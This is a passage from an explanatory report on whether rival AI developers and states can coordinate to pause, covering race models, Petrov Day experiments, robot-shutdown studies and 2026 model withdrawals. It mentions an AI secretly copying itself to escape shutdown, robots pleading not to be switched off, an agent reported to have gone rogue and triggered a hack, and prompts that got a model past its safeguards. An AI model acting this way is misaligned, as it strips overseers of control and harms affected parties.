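| Reward for holding out if the others stop | None | Possibly a large lead |
| How certain the harm is | Certain | Unknown and disputed |
| Talking and checking | Neither | Both, up to a point |
| Number of choices | One | Many, until someone builds the AI |

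The first row matters most. Someone who presses red is safe whatever happens, but a developer who carries on is still at risk, because an AI that escaped human control would threaten its makers too. Stopping alone also isn't fatal in the way that pressing blue alone is. A country that stops while its rivals continue may fall behind, but it doesn't expose itself to a danger that they escape.

Under this harm rule, developers who cared only about safety would all stop. Real developers may not, because one who continues after the others stop may gain money, fame or military power, provided the AI stays under control. The players in the money experiments faced a similar temptation to let others pay.

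The threshold for stopping AI may also be higher. If any one of ten developers could finish the AI alone, all ten must stop, as in the version of the device case where one person at the switch is enough. If building it takes more computing power than most of them can get, only a few need to agree.

On the other hand, developers can talk, make promises and try to check whether others keep them. They can also decide repeatedly whether to pause, until somebody builds the dangerous system. A state can pause for six months, see whether its rival has paused too, and resume if it hasn't, so it doesn't have to risk everything on trusting its rival once.

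### A model of two states

Critics of a ban on superintelligence often argue that each state gains by racing, whatever the others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a game between two states. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.

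In the game, each state either races or pauses, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far one state is ahead of the other.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** how much a state loses by coming second to a safe AI, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- **Cost of losing control (*C*):** how bad an uncontrolled AI would be for both states, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
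- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how unpredictable the race is.

A state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI if it raced and no chance if it paused.

The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that typical estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. These surveys concern AI in general, so they don't measure the extra danger from racing instead of pausing, which is the figure the model requires.

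The game has four possible situations:

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

### Two equal rivals

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be applied to two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. If both states make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one races after its rival has paused, its odds are multiplied by *e*^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent.

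Now suppose that losing control scores 4 points below defeat, four times the gap between defeat and victory. The table shows the average result for one state.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **Race** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state that races alone wins safely 69 per cent of the time (0.82 × 0.85) and loses control 12 per cent of the time. Its average result is 0.20 (0.69 − 0.49), which is worse than if it had paused too. But if the rival races, pausing leaves the state worse off, because it gives up an even chance of winning and lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent.

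Each state therefore does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. A state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 31 per cent likely to pause. If the harm from losing control were 2 instead of 4, the threshold would be 79 per cent.

More generally, let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *r* the risk from racing. Pausing is then the better choice in these cases:

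- If the rival pauses: *C* is at least (*W*/*r*) × (1 − *e*^(−*r*/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.
- If the rival races: *C* is at least ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (*e*^(*r*/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For the two equal states, these limits are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. The critics are right about this range, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the limits, the states are in the Trust situation. Above 8.9, each should pause even if its rival races.

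| Two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

So pausing is more likely to serve a state's own interest when coming second is less disastrous or the race is less predictable. Unpredictability helps because it makes racing less of an advantage. With σ at 0.2, a state that races alone has a 68 per cent chance of winning, down from 82.

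The problem changes when one state is ahead. Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This is Subversion. Reassurance can't solve it, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. The laggard joins the pause only when *C* is above about 3.6.

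The model favours pausing in one respect, because it assumes that after two states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence and the danger has disappeared. If pausing left a 5 per cent risk, the lower limit for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The model therefore applies to a delay that makes AI safe, and hardly at all to a permanent ban. In the model, σ measures how much luck decides the race, because the formulas always produce a winner, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

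### Arms race or assurance game?

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential earlier model in which teams can get ahead in a race by skimping on safety. Competition pushes them to take more risk, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. The model assumes that losing control is no worse than the worst possible defeat. In the example of two equal states, that means setting *C* to 0, and both then race.

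According to Roussel and colleagues, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that states face an assurance game instead, because a race threatens every side with dangers such as a war between great powers or a loss of control. The two views are compatible, since the same game can be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depending on how bad the players think a catastrophe would be.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, shows this with simpler numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. A selfish player does better by building, whatever the other side does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything, or 10 units each. Now building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if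 neither side builds. If the other side builds, joining in is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10. So each side should do what the other does.

Her game changes character as the chance of destruction rises:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice for a selfish player |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other side does |
| 45% to 90% | Do the same as the other side |
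| Above 90% | Never build |

In this game, annihilation is no worse than losing everything to the enemy. If annihilation counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the first boundary would fall from 45 to about 8 per cent. In the range where nobody should build, states would need only accurate information, not a treaty. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people all over the world avoid without any agreement.

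A common reply is that companies and countries are clearly racing already. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that their behaviour doesn't show that racing is in their interests. She imagines cities rushing to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't find out which by watching other cities rush. The point is sound, though it doesn't show that racing is against the interests of companies or countries.

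In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared building AI to crossing thin ice in a crowd, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in. One person still thinks about sprinting, because Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.

This fits AI better than the buttons do, because a single sprinter may be enough to break the ice, and the sprinter falls through it along with everyone else. It also explains why someone who would rather walk might run because they distrust the others. But the comparison makes caution look easier than it is, because there are enough riches for everybody and no stated prize for arriving first. In the model of two states, that means the winner's advantage is zero, so both should pause however small the harm from losing control. The crowd would be harder to hold back if the first to arrive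 could keep everything.

### When one developer is enough

Rivalry may lead someone to build a dangerous AI, but so may an honest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether it would do good. The most optimistic person then decides for everybody, and has probably overestimated the benefits.

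Suppose any one of ten developers can start the device. Starting it would do harm, but each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If starting it took five developers instead of one, the chance would be 0.16 per cent. To keep the total risk at 10 per cent when one developer is enough, each could be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

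The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. If all ten developers trust the same research, they are right or wrong together, and the risk falls back to 10 per cent. The curse also disappears if nobody acts until most of the others agree, although that rule can block good actions as well as bad ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a switch that turns a system off. If ten people can each stop a safe machine, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 65 per cent chance that the machine will be stopped needlessly. The emergency brake on Kaufman's train was a switch of this kind, and he now thinks the alarm was probably false. But stopping a system is often easier to undo than starting one, which is a reason to let a few people stop a dangerous system but require many to agree before starting it.

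### A small trial on Petrov Day

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm. LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss the dangers of AI, has marked the anniversary by giving people the power to take down its front page. The forum's *Petrov Day* page lists an event for every year from 2019 to 2024.

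| Year | Who had the power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 chosen users | Nobody used it |
| 2020 | 270 chosen users | One person took the page down |
| 2021 | 100 users each from LessWrong and the EA Forum, who could take down the other site's home page | Nobody used it |
| 2022 | Anyone with enough reputation points, with the requirement falling through the day | The page went down twice |
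| 2023 | No button, but 181 users could try to overrule a vote | 31 tried |
| 2024 | "Generals" on two sides of a war game | Nobody launched |

The success in 2019 was partly luck. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 went on to enter launch codes, though none of them had a real one. One person who had a real code found it in a spam folder after the event. Jeff Kaufman, who had pulled the brake on the Boston train, considered selling a launch to raise money for charity, but others persuaded him not to.

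In the following year's email, reproduced in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (2020), the organisers told 270 people that they trusted them. Each code was personal, so everyone would know who had used it. One recipient got a message from an account with an official-sounding name, saying he had to enter his code to keep the site up. He did, and the page went down for 24 hours. The organisers had looked for people with good intentions and hadn't considered how easy they would be to trick.

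Over these two years, someone used one of the 395 codes to take the page down. If every holder had the same 1 in 395 chance of launching, the chance of losing the page was about 27 per cent in 2019 and 50 per cent in 2020. One launch is too few to establish the true rate, but giving more people codes makes such a device less safe even if each of them is quite trustworthy.

In 2021 each site had an hour to retaliate after an attack, and neither was attacked. Fear may have helped prevent an attack as much as trust did. One code holder said people had privately warned her that she could face social consequences, and perhaps lose job opportunities, if she didn't take the event seriously.

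A separate experiment on Facebook that year had a different result. Its organiser promised $100 each to a malaria charity and an AI safety organisation if nobody "nuked" either, or $300 to the other if somebody nuked just one. Late that evening someone nuked the AI organisation, so the malaria charity received $300. This raised the total donated from $200 to $300, so the attacker may well have thought the attack did good.

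In 2022, a programming error let users with no reputation points take the page down, and one of them did so after less than three hours. The organisers restored it, and somebody else took it down about 21 and a half hours into the event, when 1,504 users had enough points to do so. Users could take the page down anonymously that year.

Some participants objected that the button doesn't test the unilateralist's curse, because pressing it has no public benefit that anyone could overestimate. The 2023 event comes closer to testing it. Users voted on which virtue of Petrov Day was the most important. They learned only from a later message that the winner would be the focus of the next year's event. That message also offered anyone in a minority the chance to impose their own choice. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) reports that 31 of 181 people, or 17 per cent, clicked the link to do so.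 One thought overruling the result would do little harm because he doubted any option had a majority, but 57 per cent had chosen the same one. Another panicked about the time limit, clicked within two minutes and regretted it. Seventeen of the 31 had voted with the majority, but the organisers had falsely told them they were in a minority.

The 2024 game gave players a selfish reason to attack. Under the rules in *[Completed] The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024), generals who launched without being hit would gain 1,000 reputation points each, compared with 100 if neither side launched. The two sides could talk and promised to tell each other about any launch. Nobody launched. But when a fault took the site down during one reporting period, one of the two players acting as Petrov sent a message asking for an attack to be reported if the missile count was high enough. This request had about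 a 40 per cent chance of producing a false report. The organisers who decided to skip that period didn't know about the message.

These events put a web page and some points at risk, and the participants mostly wanted the ritual to succeed, so they are poor evidence of how a government would behave with a military advantage at stake. They are better evidence that restraint can fail without anyone wanting a disaster, since a trick led to the failure in 2020 and a programming error led to the one in 2022.

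### Objections to the comparison

Stopping AI has dangers that the button dilemma leaves out. Nobody loses anything if everyone presses the same button, but if everyone stops building AI, they give up whatever it would have brought, including cures for diseases and perhaps protection against other catastrophes. The model of two states also leaves out this loss, because in it a pause takes no time. Grace also lists an argument for a late pause, similar to Bostrom's, that researchers can do the most useful safety work shortly before a dangerous AI exists.

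This is a good objection to stopping permanently or too early, but a weaker objection to ever stopping, because a late pause needs the same agreement between rivals and leaves less time to arrange it. States that expect to need a pause in five years have a reason to work out now how they would check on one another.

Another objection is that rivals would gain. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". According to Roussel and colleagues, he noted that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after the October 2025 call for a ban.

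The objection is often right about stopping alone. In the worked case with *C* at 4, a state that pauses while its rival races does worse than one that races too. But the objection doesn't count against an agreement to stop together, and it may help bring one about. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

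Grace also doubts that the side that stops always loses. In one of her models, an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed, and would make somewhat worse use of a safe AI. The best response is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's AI. If the rival ignored that work, a side certain to lose would protect nobody by doing it. Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that they make it unclear whether going faster is wise.

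The objection about probability is harder to answer. A blue presser in a losing minority certainly dies, whereas the danger from AI may be small, and nobody can measure it. Uncertainty about the danger didn't change the better choice in the device version, but it can in an AI race, because a smaller danger barely reduces the winner's prize. If racing carried a 1 per cent risk instead of 15, but still gave the same head start, the two equal states should pause together only if *C* was above about 38, and each should pause alone only if *C* was above about 171.

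Roussel and colleagues avoid such large numbers by assuming that a state's head start is proportional to the risk it takes. With a 1 per cent risk, their formulas give limits of about 3.8 and 4.2, because a state that drops so few precautions gains little by racing. Whether a low risk justifies racing therefore depends on how much speed developers gain by dropping precautions, which the paper doesn't measure.

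A *C* of 38 isn't absurd either. Someone might easily think that humanity losing control of superintelligence would be 38 times as bad as a rival country building it first. But the people who make the decision may weigh the outcomes differently. Grace observed in *Time* that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. If they care about little besides winning, they can accept the same 1 per cent estimate as the public and still choose to race.

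## What have people, companies and governments done when a system had to be switched off?

Experiments with robots show that people can find it hard to switch off even a harmless machine. This difficulty is missing from models of an AI race, in which anyone who decides to stop a machine can simply do so.

For *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had 49 people each spend eight minutes playing the code-breaking game Mastermind in a team with the iCat, a cat-faced robot 38 centimetres tall. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were clever or stupid, and whether it offered them politely or insisted on its turn. They warned players that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told the player by walkie-talkie to switch it off, and the robot immediately begged to be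 left on. The switch was a dial, and the robot's speech slowed down as the player turned it.

Software errors and other mishaps spoiled 11 of the sessions. In the other 38, every player switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others.

| Average time taken | Agreeable robot | Disagreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Stupid suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

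KAZU radio reported in 2013 that some players argued with the robot, telling it they were sorry but had to do it, and then still didn't turn the dial. The time players took is only rough evidence of moral doubt, because answering a talking robot takes time anyway. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results.

Every robot in that experiment begged, so the experiment couldn't show whether begging made a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them, and only recorded answers with the rest.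 A loudspeaker then announced that they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. In about half the sessions, Nao cried out that it was scared and asked them not to switch it off.

Of the 43 people who heard the robot, Nao, plead not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. The style of the earlier conversation had no clear effect on whether people switched it off. Some of those who left it on explained that Nao had said it didn't want to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. But sympathy doesn't account for all the refusals, since others were surprised, were curious about what Nao would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or simply said that they had a choice.

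The results only partly replicate those of the earlier experiment. Both experiments found that a robot's behaviour can delay people in switching it off, but in the second the businesslike robot delayed them most. People who switched off a pleading robot took 14.4 seconds on average if it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's sudden show of emotion clashed with people's impression that it was just a machine.

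The wording of the request may explain why nobody refused in the first experiment. Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch the robot off, whereas people in the second experiment were only told over a loudspeaker that they could. Horstmann and colleagues also describe two studies in which everyone obeyed. In one, participants gave a robot the strongest available electric shock, and in the other they smashed a small robot with a hammer. People may find it easier to act against a robot when somebody else takes responsibility for the decision.

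Some people also had trouble with the switch itself. An experimenter had shown them the button earlier, but only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off managed it on the first attempt, and 11 needed help.

### When users lose something they love

The robots weren't dangerous, and nobody had grown attached to one over months of use. OpenAI's withdrawal of its model GPT-4o shows how people react when they bear the loss themselves.

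When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the older model as a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, noting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and users protested again.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, not as an emergency measure, but the model did have a history of safety problems. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Several families later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides.

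If those allegations are true, OpenAI comforted many people by keeping GPT-4o but risked serious harm to a few. Users who get comfort from a model notice it every day, but they can't see how the model affects strangers. We can therefore judge from the users' protests how much they would lose, but not reliably whether OpenAI should have kept the model.

The protesters were also a small, self-selected group, so their protests don't show how most users felt. But the August episode shows that such a group can get a withdrawal reversed. People who lose a system know what they have lost and have a reason to complain, while the people protected by its removal may never find out that they were protected.

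### Could the machine itself be wronged?

Some people hesitate to switch off a machine because they worry about harming it, not about losing its services. One online thought experiment makes this worry as strong as possible by replacing the machine with a man.

A man is alone in a room with a button on the ceiling. If he presses it, everyone on Earth will die except him and a thousand people of his choice. All you know about him is that he is healthy and above average in intelligence, and you can't talk to him. Now and then he walks past the window, and a sniper who can see him there is waiting for your order to shoot. You won't face any consequences for giving or refusing the order.

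The man in the story stands for an advanced AI that has feelings but unknown intentions. The sniper's shot stands for switching it off, which is possible only until the AI secretly copies itself elsewhere. The story's inventor asked 20 people in the Netherlands what they would do. Sixteen said they would have the man shot, three said they would not, and one didn't know. The inventor concluded that having feelings and being innocent aren't enough to protect a being with that much power.

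With eight billion people at risk, obeying the order to shoot saves more lives on average if the chance that he presses the button is above about one in eight billion. Almost any estimate of the danger is higher than that. Anyone who refuses must therefore think it wrong to kill a person for what he might do, even when that would be expected to save lives.

One critic replied that nobody could be as certain of the facts as the story requires. This is a serious objection, because a rule to shoot anyone who might be dangerous would kill many harmless people if those giving the orders were often mistaken. Another critic thought the right target was whoever had installed the button.

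Shooting the man is also a poor comparison for switching off an AI, because he can't come back, while a company that keeps a copy of an AI can run it again later. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If being switched off is more like a long sleep than death, the AI loses less, and the case for acting while there is still time is stronger. Nobody knows whether such a sleep would harm an AI with feelings.

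In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 71 per cent of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect. Only 38 per cent supported legal rights for them, and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. These answers are compatible, because people who would feel bad about switching off a sentient machine have a good reason to oppose building one.

### An order and a voluntary delay

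Companies and governments face different pressures than a person alone with a robot does. Two decisions affecting Anthropic in 2026 show the difference between being told to stop and choosing to slow down.

| | Withdrawal in June | Training delay in November |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US Commerce Department | Anthropic |
| Who bore the cost | Anthropic and the models' users | Mainly Anthropic |
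| What was known of the danger | One reported way around a model's safeguards | No incident, but a judgement that security and alignment should be better |
| Did others have to join? | Not to remove these two models | Not to delay this training run, but yes to slow AI by much |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer networks. Three days after the release, an export control order barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

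According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

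If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to reduce this danger, because attackers could use another model. A single order removed Fable, but removing the ability described in the report would have required several other companies to withdraw their models too. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making the danger look small, and its account doesn't establish what officials knew or feared.

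The reason for the order is in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two other explanations. Some people believe Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others see the order as part of a wider quarrel that began when Anthropic tried to limit how the Pentagon used its technology.

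Some of the people who lost access had jobs reducing the danger. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders working for America's international partners. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling". He pointed out that the administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while denying these models to close allies.

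The officials who gave the order didn't bear these costs themselves. They therefore weren't tempted, as a company is, to underestimate a danger they profited from, but they also had less reason to avoid a false alarm.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos came back only for a group of American organisations approved by the government.

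During the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users were still inconvenienced after Fable returned. The pause led to an improvement in safety, though Anthropic might have been able to make it without taking the model away from everyone.

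### How one withdrawal affected other companies

The order applied only to Anthropic, but other developers could see what had happened. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer. The think tank concedes that withdrawing the models may have been legitimate, but objects to a president deciding, in secret and without clear authority from Congress, which models the public can use.

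The threat plausibly explains OpenAI's caution, although the company might have agreed to the request anyway. A government that can credibly order companies to stop also solves part of their coordination problem, because each company can expect its rivals to face the same demand, but only if the demands are consistent. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models were covered.

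Two members of Congress proposed a more formal power in July. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). They announced it days after OpenAI said one of its AI agents had gone rogue in a security test and triggered a hack of the company Hugging Face.

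The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This is a sensible precaution whoever makes the decision, since the legal authority to shut down a system is of little use if nobody is able to do it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

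### What does a six-week delay achieve?

Anthropic's later decision was voluntary. In September 2026 its chief executive called for slower improvement in AI so that safety work could keep up, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve security for the model and its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full.

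Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to measure what Anthropic might lose to its rivals, but it is much less useful for judging how far the delay postpones the danger.

The AI Futures Project estimated that effect with a model of AI progress. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), reports that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. On those figures, Anthropic has to delay the run by 14 to 21 days to push back dangerous capabilities by one day. The effect is small mainly because the company's other researchers can keep developing better methods while the training run waits.

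Lifland expects more from another Anthropic commitment, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. The table shows the median effects if waiting periods of different lengths applied to models the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
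|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the longer period is a legislative proposal that Anthropic hasn't adopted. They still show that what a company pauses can matter more than how long, because a short wait that applies to every new model delays progress more than one longer wait before a single training run.

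Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was a sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise. The doubt is reasonable, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company sacrificed anything by delaying or already had a gap in its schedule. Rivals who can't tell have less reason to delay in response.

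### Why not stop completely?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

A commenter defending him supposed, as a rough illustration, that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stopped and a competitor took its place, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points, so the commenter argued that stopping alone would be a mistake.

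The calculation is correct if the numbers are, but any developer that considers itself the safest can make the same argument, and most of those developers must be wrong. Like the objection that rivals would gain, this argument counts only against one company stopping alone, and Amodei supports legislation that would bind every company.

The deeper disagreement with Lifland is about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. If so, slowing down only American companies would not be enough. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would want the United States to resume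 development as slowly as it can without losing.

A domestic slowdown may provide enough time if Amodei is right that the right choices can make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, it can only be a start, and the central question becomes whether China joins. Neither can prove his estimate. That uncertainty favours a pause if America could reverse it later, but less so if even a short pause would give China a permanent lead.

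### What the public and AI researchers say

Polls before the events of 2026 found that most Americans favoured caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition. Its figure combines people who want to wait with people who never want the technology built, so it does not measure support for a permanent ban.

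Support remained high when a poll question included a drawback. In spring 2025 the polling company Gallup asked Americans to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. But slower development is a distant drawback, and many respondents may not have minded it. Users of GPT-4o were upset at losing a system they already used, and Gallup's question didn't ask about that kind of loss.

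Voters also preferred caution when a poll mentioned a race between countries. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could have chosen it for that reason. The poll therefore doesn't show that people would accept a pause if China carried on.

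These polls used different questions and samples, so we can't tell by comparing their totals how much a personal loss or a foreign rival would reduce support. As in the button dilemma, respondents also didn't have to live with the result of their choice.

AI researchers were more divided when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them in 2023 what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

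| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35 per cent of the researchers wanted slower progress and 38 per cent wanted it faster. They know more about AI than the public does, but many have careers that depend on it, so any difference between their views and the public's could reflect expertise, self-interest or both. They were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival can't explain why so few chose to slow down. "Current speed" meant the speed of 2023.
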